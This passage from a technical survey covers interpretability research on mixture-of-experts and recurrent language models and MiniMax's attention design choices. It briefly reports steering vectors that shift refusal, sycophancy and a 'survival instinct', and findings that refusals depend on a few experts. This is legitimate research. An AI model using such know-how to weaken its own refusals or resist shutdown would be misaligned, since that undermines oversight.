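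Retention could still add its own mismatch, since the forms it uses for training and generation round differently. To measure this, researchers could repeat Ma and colleagues' comparison on a retention model and a transformer of the same size, computing the output layer of both in 32-bit precision.

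## What interpretability studies find inside mixture-of-experts models

The router's choices give researchers information that a dense model can't provide. If each expert had one job, such as handling legal text or closing brackets, those choices would show roughly what the model was doing at each step. Researchers could then study whole experts instead of single neurons (the intermediate numbers that a feed-forward block computes). Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 6,144 experts across its 48 layers, which contain about 4.7 million neurons in total.

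### Three features in two neurons

Single neurons are hard to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features of the text. One cause is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent French text, closing brackets and city names. It can give each feature a direction 120 degrees from the others:

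| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French text | 1 | 0 |
| Closing bracket | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| City name | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 reacts to all three features and neuron 2 to two of them. A later layer can still test for a feature by taking the dot product with its direction and setting negative results to zero. When only French text is present, the tests give 1 for French and 0 for the other two features. When a closing bracket appears in French text, the neurons hold the sum of the two rows, (0.5, 0.87), and the tests for French and for the bracket each give 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

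Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. If two neurons store two features in the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), the features don't interfere with each other, but each neuron responds to both features.

An MoE model might need less superposition than a dense one because it has more neurons for the same amount of computation, and features handled by different experts don't have to share neurons.

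### Toy models with known features

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this idea on autoencoders, small networks that compress a list of numbers and then reconstruct it. Each input had 100 numbers, one for each feature, and each number was zero with a set probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The dense network compressed the input into 20 hidden numbers, while the MoE networks divided the same 20 among 4, 10 or 20 experts.

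They measured superposition by adding up the squared lengths of the feature directions and dividing by the number of hidden numbers. The example above gives 3/2 = 1.5 features per dimension, and anything above 1 indicates superposition. The dense network had the most features per dimension, while the MoE networks tended to stay near 1. The dense network also reconstructed its inputs more accurately at every level of sparsity, although the gap shrank as the number of experts grew. It had the advantage of more computation per input, since it used all 20 hidden numbers while the MoE networks used only four or five.

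Chaudhari and colleagues also report that superposition fell as they added experts, but this trend is less certain than the contrast with the dense network. They average over the experts and then divide by k, which rises from 1 to 2 to 5 across the three MoE networks. If the weights in the average already add up to 1, as the definition suggests, the division alone would lower the figure as k rises.

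Another test, using 100 networks with ten experts each, found that few experts were free of superposition, even though there was less of it. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 represented no feature without superposition and 387 represented only one. The router tended to choose these 387 for the right inputs. When an expert's one superposition-free feature was the only active feature, the router picked that expert 67 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent overall.

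These measurements are possible because the experimenters know every feature in the synthetic data in advance. In real text, nobody knows how many features there are, and many occur together, whereas the synthetic features were independent. The toy networks also have no attention and don't predict anything. The experiments therefore show that routing can reduce superposition, but not how much it does so in a language model.

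### Neurons inside real experts

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the effect in six MoE and six dense language models. They used 58 concepts that software can label automatically, such as adverbs, LaTeX fractions, function calls and words in capitals. For each concept, they did the following:

1. They collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept.
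2. In each dense block or expert, they found the k neurons whose average activity differed most between the two halves.
3. They trained a simple classifier to detect the concept from those k neurons alone.
4. They kept the score from the best layer and, in MoE models, from the best expert.

If the classifier can detect a concept from one neuron, that neuron is largely dedicated to the concept, whereas a concept that requires dozens is spread across them. The score was F1, which is 1 when a classifier finds every example of the concept and raises no false alarms.

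The MoE models scored higher on nearly every concept. The gap was widest when the classifiers used a single neuron, where the MoE models often scored close to 1, and it narrowed as the classifiers for dense models used more neurons. Sparser MoE models also scored higher. Mixtral-8x7B, which uses two of eight experts, beat its dense counterparts but scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses eight of 128.

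Herbst and colleagues matched dense and MoE models by active parameters, and by family where they could. They also compared OLMoE with the dense OLMo-7B, which has about as many total parameters and uses all of them on each token. OLMoE still did better, so a larger total parameter count doesn't explain its lead. But the models were not matched by training text, so differences in training data could contribute to any of these gaps.

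The difference in the number of neurons is a more serious problem. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 13 times as many as the dense Qwen3-4B, and OLMoE has three times as many as OLMo-7B. Choosing the best neuron from a larger set gives a higher score even if the typical neuron is no cleaner. The result does show that a researcher looking for a "LaTeX fraction" neuron is more likely to find a good one in an MoE model, but it is weaker evidence about the average neuron.

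The experiment also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, which could leave the two classes unequal. If 95 per cent of an expert's tokens were examples of the concept, a classifier that always answered yes would score 0.97, compared with 0.67 on equal classes. Unless Herbst and colleagues rebalanced the classes after this step, some of the near-perfect scores may reflect the router's sorting more than the neurons.

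A good score also doesn't rule out that a neuron responds to a second kind of token. A neuron that responded to both LaTeX fractions and spice names would still pass the test for fractions, because few of the other tokens would be spice names.

### What whole experts seem to do

Herbst and colleagues next tried to describe whole experts. For each expert in 14 layers of three models, they found the passages where it contributed most to the token's vector, measured as the router's weight times the length of the expert's output. A language model read 20 of these passages, along with the tokens that the expert made more likely, and wrote a one-sentence label. A second language model then used the label to distinguish ten more of that expert's passages from ten belonging to other experts. Most labels scored above 0.8.

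The labels describe narrow jobs more often than broad subjects:

| Model and layer | What the expert does |
|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 1 | Continues chemical and biological word parts, such as "amine" in "glutamine" |
| ERNIE-4.5, layer 15 | Continues phrases after words such as "and" or "or" |
| OLMoE, layer 4 | Handles patent and legal citations |
| OLMoE, layer 15 | Closes brackets and environments in LaTeX |
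| Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 44 | Continues the names of Iranian provinces, counties and districts |

To check whether the labels predict behaviour, Herbst and colleagues wrote new sentences for 30 OLMoE experts. In "the elephant in the room", for example, an expert for idioms should be active at the second "the" and make "room" more likely. In most cases the expected expert was among the eight largest contributors to the target word, but OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so almost any expert that the router picks will meet this criterion. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80 per cent of the time, compared with the 87.5 per cent expected from random routing. The test suggests that the labels help predict when the router will pick an expert, but it is weaker evidence about what the expert contributes. Switching experts off and measuring the change in the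 output would test the expert's contribution directly.

One OLMoE expert got the label "second half of common abbreviations" because 11 of its 20 passages contained "i.e.". The expert also completed "jungle" and "Nissen", added the colon after a drive letter in file paths, and continued web addresses. The label scored only 0.46 because no short description covers all of these.

### One expert with several unrelated jobs

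Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp* that a typical expert has many small, unrelated specialisms. They studied OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b with sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions and rewrite each of a model's vectors as a sum of a few of them. These directions, called features, are often easier to describe than neurons.

One study estimated which features most influenced whether the router picked each expert. It kept the top 20 features per expert, used a language model to describe each one, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert with one subject would have all 20 features in one group, while 20 random features would fall into about 16.6 groups. The averages were 10.8 for OLMoE and 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b, each measured in one late layer. The experts were thus more coherent than chance but far from having a single subject;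 one handled both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs".

Grouping descriptions by meaning may exaggerate the variety. Closing a bracket in LaTeX and closing one in Python are similar jobs, but their descriptions could end up in different groups. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether an expert's tokens need similar processing even when their subjects differ.

Unrelated specialisms might share an expert for two reasons. First, topics such as spices and preprocessor directives seldom appear in the same text, so they interfere little with each other. Superposition likewise works best for features that rarely occur together. Second, training uses balancing losses, which Falke and colleagues showed can blur specialisation when computed from token counts over too few sequences.

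Lasy and colleagues also applied Herbst and colleagues' labelling method under a stricter test. A language model had to predict from the description whether the router had picked the expert for any highlighted token in a passage. Only 15 per cent of the passages were positive examples, close to the share of tokens that an average expert receives. The F1 scores, averaged over layers, were:

| Description | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
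|---|---|---|
| None, always predicting that the expert is active | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| Labels made by the method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| RouterInterp, which combines 45 features per expert | 0.492 | 0.602 |

The scores above 0.8 in the original test look less impressive beside this table. With ten positive and ten negative passages, answering yes every time scores 0.67. On OLMoE, 19 per cent of the labels were so narrow that they scored zero in the stricter test. Lasy and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, but much of the gap in scores comes from the difference between the two tests.

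The two tests cover different parts of an expert's work. Each OLMoE expert receives an average of one token in eight, or about 250,000 of the two million tokens that Herbst and colleagues processed. They drew each label and its positive test examples from the 40 passages where the expert contributed most. A label such as "closes LaTeX brackets" can describe those passages correctly but explain little of what the expert does with its other tokens, because LaTeX brackets don't make up an eighth of ordinary text.

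The findings about neurons and experts can both be true. An OLMoE expert has 1,024 neurons, so it could have one for spices and another for preprocessor directives. Each neuron would be easy to interpret, but the router's choice of that expert would not reveal which one mattered. The routing record is therefore much less useful than originally hoped. Even RouterInterp's longer descriptions are often wrong about whether an expert is in use.

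Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, cite findings that refusals in some MoE models depend heavily on a few experts. Lasy and colleagues caution that such results show that an expert is involved in a behaviour, but don't show that this is all it does. For example, an expert that is often active on Spanish text may still process mostly text in other languages.

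### Topic, syntax and context

Early studies found little sign that experts specialise by topic. The Mixtral paper, quoted by Lasy and colleagues, reported surprise at finding no obvious patterns by topic. Other reports linked routing to syntax or to individual tokens. The OpenMoE paper, on an early open model, concluded that context had little effect on which experts a token was routed to.

Later models behave differently. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, placed the word "apple" in everyday text and in code and recorded gpt-oss-20b's routing. The two uses shared many experts in the first layer but fewer in later layers. Wang and colleagues suspect that OpenMoE was not trained for long enough. Their broader explanation is that tokens with similar vectors get similar router scores, and therefore similar experts. Vectors in early layers mostly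 reflect the token itself, while those in later layers also contain context added by attention.

The type of router also affects whether experts specialise by topic. *ReMoE* (2024) compared a standard router with one that uses ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, in small models with eight experts. Most experts in the standard model received a similar mix of books, code, scientific papers and web text. In the ReLU model, one expert in a middle layer received more than half the tokens from arXiv, GitHub and StackExchange. A lack of topic experts in one model is therefore weak evidence that MoE models in general lack them.

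Experts seem to settle fairly early into whatever roles they take on. *OLMoE* compared the router's choices during pretraining with those of the finished model on the same text. After 40 per cent of pretraining, up to about 80 per cent of the choices matched, compared with the 12.5 per cent expected from random routing.

The sequence of experts a token is routed through across several layers, or its path, may be more informative than the expert chosen in any one layer. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) recorded the top-ranked expert in each of nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b for about ten million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish. Tokens with the same path often had related meanings, even in different languages. For example, "overseas" shared a path with its Chinese equivalents 海外 and 境外. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon took visibly different paths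 in a Python type annotation, before a list and in a time of day.

Narrow groups are partly expected, because 32 experts in nine layers allow about 35 trillion paths. For a fairer comparison, Ye and colleagues therefore split each vector into the part that affects the router's scores and the part that doesn't, then grouped tokens by each part separately. At least 95 per cent of the groups were interpretable either way. But in samples of ten tokens, groups based on the routing part contained 4.3 different tokens on average, against 1.1 for groups based on the rest of the vector. The routing part thus groups different words with a similar function, while the other groups are mostly repetitions of one word.

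They also found that the routing part carried little information about language, word identity or position in the middle layers, though it carried more in the first and last layers. Early reports that routing follows individual tokens may therefore describe the outer layers better than the middle ones. A path is a less convenient unit of analysis than an expert because there are far too many paths to label, and most will never occur.

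### Models designed to be interpretable

Some researchers design models whose parts are easier to interpret from the start. MoE-X, the design in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025), has a router that favours experts with more interpretable activations. Monet uses many more experts than usual so that each can be more specific. Lasy and colleagues point out that one such model needed more experts than is optimal for the compute used.

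*Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) describes a model with 256 experts whose router compares the direction of each token's vector with a set of anchors. Its experts included one for storms and one for superlatives. An ordinary router trained the same way grouped tokens about equally well, so the new router does not explain this specialization.

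Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, measured the drop in quality more directly. In a standard MoE layer, two experts can change the same numbers in a token's vector. In their MoWE design, each of 768 experts reads the whole vector but changes only one of its numbers, and the router picks 38 experts per token. The researchers trained two models of each kind on ten billion tokens, with roughly equal arithmetic per token.

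They then had a language model describe each number in the layer's output from passages where it was large, and test the description on new passages. The readability score is higher when a description fits its own number better than it fits others:

| Model | Total parameters | Loss | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 103.5 million | 2.452 | 0.375 |
| Standard MoE | 363.7 million | 2.22 | 0.268 |
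| MoWE | 274.2 million | 2.417 | 0.523 |

MoWE is the most readable, but its perplexity is about 22 per cent higher than the standard MoE's. It only slightly outperforms the dense model, despite having more than twice as many parameters. MoWE therefore loses most of the quality gain that usually justifies using experts.

Mankash and colleagues found the standard MoE less readable than the dense model, which seems to contradict Herbst and colleagues. However, they examined the layer's output after adding the experts together, while Herbst and colleagues examined neurons inside the experts. An expert's neurons can be easy to interpret even if its output overlaps with that of other experts.

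MoWE's numbers also affect predictions in the way their descriptions suggest. After "A right angle is 90", the model predicts "degrees". When Mankash and colleagues copied seven active numbers from that prompt into "A rectangle has four", the prediction changed from "sides" to "degrees". This is one chosen example, but the intervention shows that the numbers affect the prediction, which a label that fits a set of passages cannot show.

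### Sparse autoencoders for existing models

A developer could instead keep an ordinary model and train a sparse autoencoder on it. Doing this with the dense model raised readability from 0.375 to 0.489, close to MoWE's 0.523, without changing the model's predictions. Researchers have also applied the technique to large MoE models, including DeepSeek-R1 in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025).

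Using the router's choice of experts may make sparse autoencoders more accurate. In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) gave each of the 128 experts in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B its own dictionary of 512 features. For each token, the autoencoder uses only the dictionaries of the eight active experts and picks up to four features from each. This method reproduced 51.8 per cent of the variation in the experts' outputs. The figure was 48.1 per cent when they divided the same number of features by the router's ranking (first choice, second choice and so on) instead of by expert, and 38.7 per cent when they reassigned the dictionaries to experts at random for each text.

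Part of the advantage arises because each expert's output can vary in at most 704 of the vector's 2,816 dimensions, so knowing which expert ran already narrows down the possible outputs. Training also took 10 to 12 per cent longer than with the dictionaries divided by rank. Bistras and Johnson have not yet tested whether people can interpret the features, or how much worse the model would predict text if the reconstructed outputs replaced the real ones.

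## What interpretability studies find inside recurrent models

A retention layer has no softmax, but its parallel form still gives a weight for every pair of tokens. Researchers can therefore map these weights for a retention head just as they can for an attention head.

### A map for three tokens

In the earlier example with a decay rate of 0.5, three tokens had queries of 1, 1 and 2, keys of 1, 2 and 1, and values of 3, 1 and 2. The head's map is:

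| | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Weight on token 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At token 1 | 1 | – | – | 3 |
| At token 2 | 0.5 | 2 | – | 3.5 |
| At token 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 7.5 |

Multiplying a weight by the token's value gives that token's contribution. In the last row, the contributions of 1.5, 2 and 4 add up to the output. Because the decay depends only on distance, a researcher knows in advance how far back each head reaches, and can divide a weight by the decay to see how well the query and key matched.

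The retention map is harder to read than an attention map because its weights can be negative and needn't sum to 1. If the second key were −2, the last row would be 0.5, −2 and 2, and the output would be 3.5. The third token alone would contribute 4, more than the total. The rescaling that Sun and colleagues use for numerical precision doesn't fix this. Its last step, applied on its own, divides a row by the absolute value of its sum only when that value is above 1. It would turn the original row into 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9 but leave the row with the negative weight unchanged, because that row sums to 0.5.

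GroupNorm and the gate then alter the output. GroupNorm divides by a standard deviation that depends on all the tokens together, so deleting one token changes the scale of the others' contributions. The gate can remove a contribution altogether. For example, if one token has weight 4 and value (1, 0), another has weight 1 and value (0, 1), and the gate is (0, 1), only the second token's contribution remains, even though the first has four times the weight in the map.

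*Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Wolf, Zimerman and Ali, 2024) includes the gate and normalisation in the attention map. It writes the retention layer as GRx, where R holds the weights and G is a diagonal matrix representing those two steps. A diagonal matrix can rescale numbers but can't subtract their mean, so that part of GroupNorm needs separate treatment. The gate also differs for each number in the vector, so a head whose value vectors contain 512 numbers has 512 maps instead of one. Wolf and colleagues give the formula for RetNet but don't test it on a trained RetNet.

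The state alone isn't enough to draw any of these maps, because different inputs can produce the same state. In the example, the three tokens leave a state of 3.75, but so would a single token with a key of 1 and a value of 3.75.

There seem to be no published studies of what a trained RetNet's heads or states have learned. Yang and colleagues list dozens of applications of retention, from image segmentation to battery monitoring, but these are not studies of the mechanism. The evidence has to come from related layers, mainly Mamba, RWKV and Gated DeltaNet.

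### Hidden attention in Mamba

Mamba has a similar map, as Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) showed in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*. Unrolling its recurrence gives the weight of token j in the output at token i:

αᵢⱼ = Cᵢ (Aⱼ₊₁ × … × Aᵢ) Bⱼ

Cᵢ acts as the query, Bⱼ acts as the key, and the product in the middle is the decay between the two tokens. If every A equalled γ, the product would be γⁱ⁻ʲ, as in retention. In Mamba, A depends on the token and differs between channels, so each channel has its own map. A small vision model in the study has 384 channels per layer, while a comparable transformer has three heads. Ali and colleagues average the maps over the channels, which makes them manageable but hides any differences between channels. Before the gate, the 6.7-billion-parameter RetNet has only 16 maps per layer, so it should be easier to inspect than Mamba.

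To test whether the maps are informative, Ali and colleagues blacked out parts of images, starting with those the map rated most relevant, and measured the classifier's accuracy. A good map makes accuracy fall quickly. Wolf and colleagues repeated the test with a map that also includes Mamba's gate, its activation functions and its convolution, which mixes neighbouring tokens before the recurrence. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

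| How the map combines layers | Mamba, recurrence only | Mamba, with the other parts | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 17.3 | 13.3 | 20.7 |
| Multiplying the layers' maps | 18.8 | 12.8 | 20.6 |
| Also using gradients for the predicted class | 16.6 | 11.4 | 15.4 |

Ali and colleagues warn against using such scores to rank models by how explainable they are. Mamba's accuracy was also lower than the transformer's when they used their own map to black out the *least* relevant parts first, so Mamba may just be more sensitive to missing patches. The comparison between the two Mamba maps is sounder, and the fuller map did better on both tests.

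It is unclear whether a RetNet map should include the gate. In an ablation, Wolf and colleagues measured how well the highlighted area overlapped with the object in the picture. The full map scored 62.5. Leaving out the gate reduced this to 55.8, and leaving out the convolution instead reduced it to 50.6, below the 53.2 for the recurrence alone. The gate therefore seems to help only in combination with the convolution, which RetNet doesn't have. On Mamba language models, the fuller map improved one test score by about 2 per cent and another by 10 per cent or more.

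### Steering, lenses and probes

Many interpretability tools don't need a map of attention weights. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, applied three methods developed on transformers to Mamba and RWKV. RWKV is closer to retention than Mamba is, because it uses a form of linear attention and its fifth version has a matrix as its state.

The first method, steering, changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal vectors. Paulo and colleagues computed the added vector by averaging the differences between the model's internal vectors on pairs of prompts that gave opposite answers to the same multiple-choice question. They tested seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and a survival instinct. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was 0.15 in a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model and 0.2 in a transformer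 of similar size pretrained on the same text. Steering had little effect on some behaviours, such as sycophancy, in either model. RWKV also responded less than Llama 2, but more consistently from layer to layer.

Paulo and colleagues expected recurrent models to be easier to steer because of their compressed state, so they also tried adding a vector to the state. This worked, but combining it with ordinary steering brought only a slight gain, perhaps because ordinary steering already changes the state. In one example, they took the difference between RWKV's states after instructions to write in French and in English, added it once just before the answer, and the model wrote its story about dogs in French. In a retention layer, a vector added once would fade at the decay rate, so steering a long answer might require adding it repeatedly.

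The second method, the tuned lens, uses a small trained map for each layer to turn the layer's vectors into predictions of the next token. As in transformers, the predictions improved steadily with depth. Mamba's early layers predicted worse than those of the other models. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's use of one table for both input and output tokens, which is unrelated to recurrence. The lens only requires that layers normalise their input and add their output to the token's vector. RetNet's layers do both, so the lens should work there too.

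For the third method, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and the matching transformer to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to find the correct answer in each model's vectors on easy questions with Alice, then tested them on hard questions with Bob. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a true answer above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. Averaged over 11 tasks, six kinds of probe scored 0.71 to 0.78 on Mamba and 0.66 to 0.75 on the transformer. Scores varied widely by task. With one common probe, both models scored above 0.95 on judging sentiment and about 0.5 on squaring numbers.

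All three methods carried over with little or no change, whereas attention maps needed a new derivation for each kind of layer. But steering and probing only show that information is present and usable. To find out how the model computes it, researchers have begun to apply circuit analysis to Mamba, changing individual parts and following the effects. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) uses a standard test from work on GPT-2, in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) also cites two studies that located where Mamba recalls facts.

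### How a hybrid looks up an item

Qiao and colleagues had found that hybrid models rely on their full-attention layers for distant text. Zeng and colleagues asked what the recurrent layers contribute. They studied Qwen3.5, which has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each full-attention layer, and Granite 4.0, which has 40 layers, four with full attention and the rest with Mamba-2. In each prompt, they listed eight key-value pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked the model for the value of one key.

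Zeng and colleagues first cut off all layers after a given point. In Qwen3.5-9B, retrieval accuracy stayed at chance until they kept layer 19, a full-attention layer, and then jumped two thirds of the way to the full model's level. This places the first successful lookup at an attention layer. Removing only the attention layers would have been a more direct test, but they did not do that.

Next they took two prompts with the same list but different questions and copied parts of the computation from one into the other. The important part turned out to be the block of three Gated DeltaNet layers just before layer 19:

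| Copied from the other prompt | Share of cases with the other prompt's answer |
|---|---|
| The block's output at the last token | 99% |
| The block's state just before the last token | 99% |
| The block's input at the last token | 0% |
| The state of the first block or of the preceding one | 0% |

The block's state therefore encodes which key was requested. Zeng and colleagues then recomputed the attention at layer 19 using a query formed without the block, and it favoured the right entry in only about half of the prompts. With keys formed without the block, it favoured the right entry in every prompt. The recurrent layers thus build the query that the attention layer uses to find the value in its cache.

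Two common tests for such a circuit would have missed it. Copying the output of any one of the three layers never changed the answer. Removing the whole block left accuracy at 100 per cent because later attention layers compensated, even though layer 19's attention to the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06. Smaller models have less of this redundancy. Removing the corresponding block cut accuracy to 13 per cent in Qwen3.5-0.8B and to zero in Granite's one-billion-parameter model.

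In larger models, several blocks contribute to the same function. Removing all of these blocks left the dense Qwen3.5-27B at 100 per cent but reduced the MoE model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to 34 per cent. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that MoE models have less redundancy. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that changing an intermediate layer of an MoE model can change which experts later layers select, which makes the direct effect of the change hard to separate from the effect of different routing.

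The job doesn't seem to depend on one particular type of recurrent layer. Zeng and colleagues replaced the block in the small Granite model with the one from Qwen3.5-0.8B, using fitted linear maps to translate between the two models' vectors. Accuracy was 92 per cent, compared with 24 per cent when a simple linear layer replaced the block and 1 per cent when nothing did. Granite's Mamba-2 layer can therefore do this job without DeltaNet's ability to overwrite old values.

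Both layers have input-dependent decay. Retention lacks it but may not need it here, because the requested key appears again a few tokens before the answer, and even RetNet's fastest-decaying head keeps 85 per cent of a token's weight five tokens later. If retention can also build the query, fixed decay is even less likely to explain the near-zero recall that Wang and colleagues reported for RetNet hybrids. Nobody seems to have run Zeng and colleagues' experiment on such a hybrid.

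*Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) also gives a theoretical reason to divide work between recurrent layers and attention. It constructs a task that is easy for a hybrid of Gated DeltaNet and attention but hard for either alone. Pure Gated DeltaNet fails if its state is too small relative to the input, however many intermediate steps it writes. Pure attention has to write a number of steps that grows at least polynomially with the size of the input. The proof shows that a division of labour can be useful, and the copying experiments found one that emerged in training.

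### How much of a model a circuit explains

The tasks in these studies are simple and the models fairly small. Zeng and colleagues used single-token words, lists of eight pairs and 100 prompts per format. Their largest model has 35 billion parameters, an eightieth of Kimi K3's total, and the recurrent models that Paulo and colleagues tested have at most seven billion. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still treats basic questions as open, such as how recurrent states store and update information, whether they use superposition, and how to trace a cause through many updates. Superposition seems likely in a retention state, because the keys of a long text have to overlap there.

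Even a well-tested circuit covers only part of what a model does. Keeping 24 of Qwen3.5-9B's 32 layers preserved 94 per cent of its retrieval performance above guessing, but only 47 per cent of its performance on tests of knowledge and common sense. The first block of recurrent layers is a clearer example. Removing it destroyed retrieval, and Zeng and colleagues found that its role in the task was to preserve each token's identity. Replacing it with a linear layer that processes each token separately restored retrieval to 100 per cent, but raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text from 10.6 to 44.7. The block must therefore also do much that the retrieval circuit doesn't explain.

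## Which architectures developers have put into use

A developer that builds a product on an architecture has judged it good enough to pay for at full scale, which is a stronger commitment than publishing a good result in a paper. But the decision also depends on the developer's chips, what its software supports, the price it can charge and which architectures its engineers have trained before.

Marin's 535-billion-parameter model is a well-documented example. According to Dial, the team had 768 Nvidia GB200 processors from 15 July 2026 and wanted the best model it could finish by December, which left about 80 days for training. The team compared designs on how well they learned, how fast they would generate text and, most importantly, how much of the processors' peak arithmetic speed training could use. It chose three sliding-window layers, each reaching back 2,048 tokens, for every full-attention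 layer. The same experiments might have led to a different model with other processors or a later deadline.

### MiniMax gives up lightning attention

MiniMax tried linear attention at full scale and then dropped it. The model in *MiniMax-01*, from January 2025, has lightning attention, a form of linear attention, in seven of every eight layers and full attention in the eighth. In preliminary tests, this hybrid beat versions that used sliding-window attention instead of lightning attention, with windows of 256 to 1,024 tokens, especially at finding a fact hidden in a long text. MiniMax kept the design for its reasoning model M1 that June. In October it released M2, which has 230 billion parameters, 9.8 billion of them active, and full attention in all 62 layers.

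Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explained the change in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* The earlier hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at complex multi-step reasoning. MiniMax devised tests for this weakness that needed less computation, and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention, but didn't know whether those tests would predict the performance of a still larger model. Finding out would have taken a lot of computation, because harder tasks need far more of it before a difference can be distinguished from chance.

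The other reason was software. In theory, linear attention needs less computation than full attention from a few thousand tokens, but Haohai Sun writes that in practice many linear layers leave the processor waiting for data from memory, even during training. Low-precision states, prefix caching and speculative decoding were also unsolved problems, though all three seemed fixable.

The technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), gives figures, but they are for hybrids with sliding windows:

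| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens (RULER) | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens (RULER) | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating into English with reference material in the prompt (MTOB) | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Software engineering, after fine-tuning (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
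| Telecom customer service, after fine-tuning (τ²-Bench) | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| Retail customer service, after fine-tuning (τ²-Bench) | 62.3 | 67.5 |

The hybrid did about as well as full attention on short texts but much worse on long ones. In *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, Raschka says the result is not a simple win for full attention, partly because the hybrid did better on two of the agent tests.

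The figures are also of little use for judging lightning attention, because the report describes its weaknesses without giving scores. In MiniMax's earlier tests, lightning attention had ranked above sliding windows. MiniMax made these hybrids by converting a model pretrained with full attention. Haohai Sun explains that the heads that retrieve distant text form early in pretraining and that later training can hardly change them. A model trained as a hybrid from the start might therefore have done better.

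Another developer did get good results from sliding windows. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) says that hybrids of sliding-window and full attention can match or beat full attention alone if each head has a learned attention sink. Softmax weights normally add up to 1, so a head has to spread its weight over the tokens in its window even when none of them matters. If the window holds two tokens with scores of 0, each gets a weight of 0.5. A sink with a score of 2 adds e² to the softmax denominator, which lowers each weight to 0.11, and the rest goes to no token. Haohai Sun denies that sinks explain MiniMax's failure, and the two companies' training differed in too many ways to show whether they do.

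Scholak, whose own team builds hybrids, read MiniMax's decision as a sign that efficient attention was a sound idea but that current tools were not ready for it at MiniMax's scale. To choose which attention to keep, Scholak suggested the method used in Nvidia's Jet-Nemotron project, which trained a network in which every layer could switch between several kinds of attention, then searched for the best combination. Three full-attention, seven sliding-window and 26 linear layers can be arranged in about 30.5 billion ways. But Nvidia had demonstrated the method only on models with two to four billion parameters.

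Scholak's reading fits half of MiniMax's explanation. Better software would make a hybrid cheaper to run, but it would not fix weak multi-step reasoning. MiniMax also decided without being sure about that weakness, since its improved hybrid had passed the tests the company had the resources to run.

### Reading only part of the cache

MiniMax left full attention again with M3 in June 2026, but it did not go back to lightning attention. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 57 of M3's 60 layers use sparse attention. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, describe how a layer chooses which parts of the cache to read:

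1. The layer divides the earlier text into blocks of 128 tokens.
2. A small extra set of queries and keys gives every earlier token a score, and each block takes the score of its best token.
3. The layer picks the 16 best blocks, always including the current one.
4. It runs ordinary softmax attention over the tokens in those blocks, at most 2,048 of them.

A million-token text has about 7,800 blocks, so the layer reads roughly 0.2 per cent of the text. The scoring still covers every token, so the total work grows with the square of the length, but much more slowly than in full attention. At a million tokens, Lai and colleagues calculate that attention needs 28.4 times less computation per new token, and they measured text generation at 7.6 times the speed.

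Choosing which blocks to read resembles choosing experts. The choice has no useful gradient, so Lai and colleagues train the scoring part separately to imitate the main attention's weights. When two blocks score almost equally, a rounding error could also change which one a layer reads, just as it can change an MoE router's choice of expert.

The evidence on the quality of sparse attention is better than what MiniMax published about lightning attention. Lai and colleagues compared sparse with full attention in a 109-billion-parameter MoE model, trained from scratch on three trillion tokens, and found that the two performed about equally well. MiniMax claims only that sparse attention matched full attention on "the vast majority of capabilities", so it may have done worse on some.

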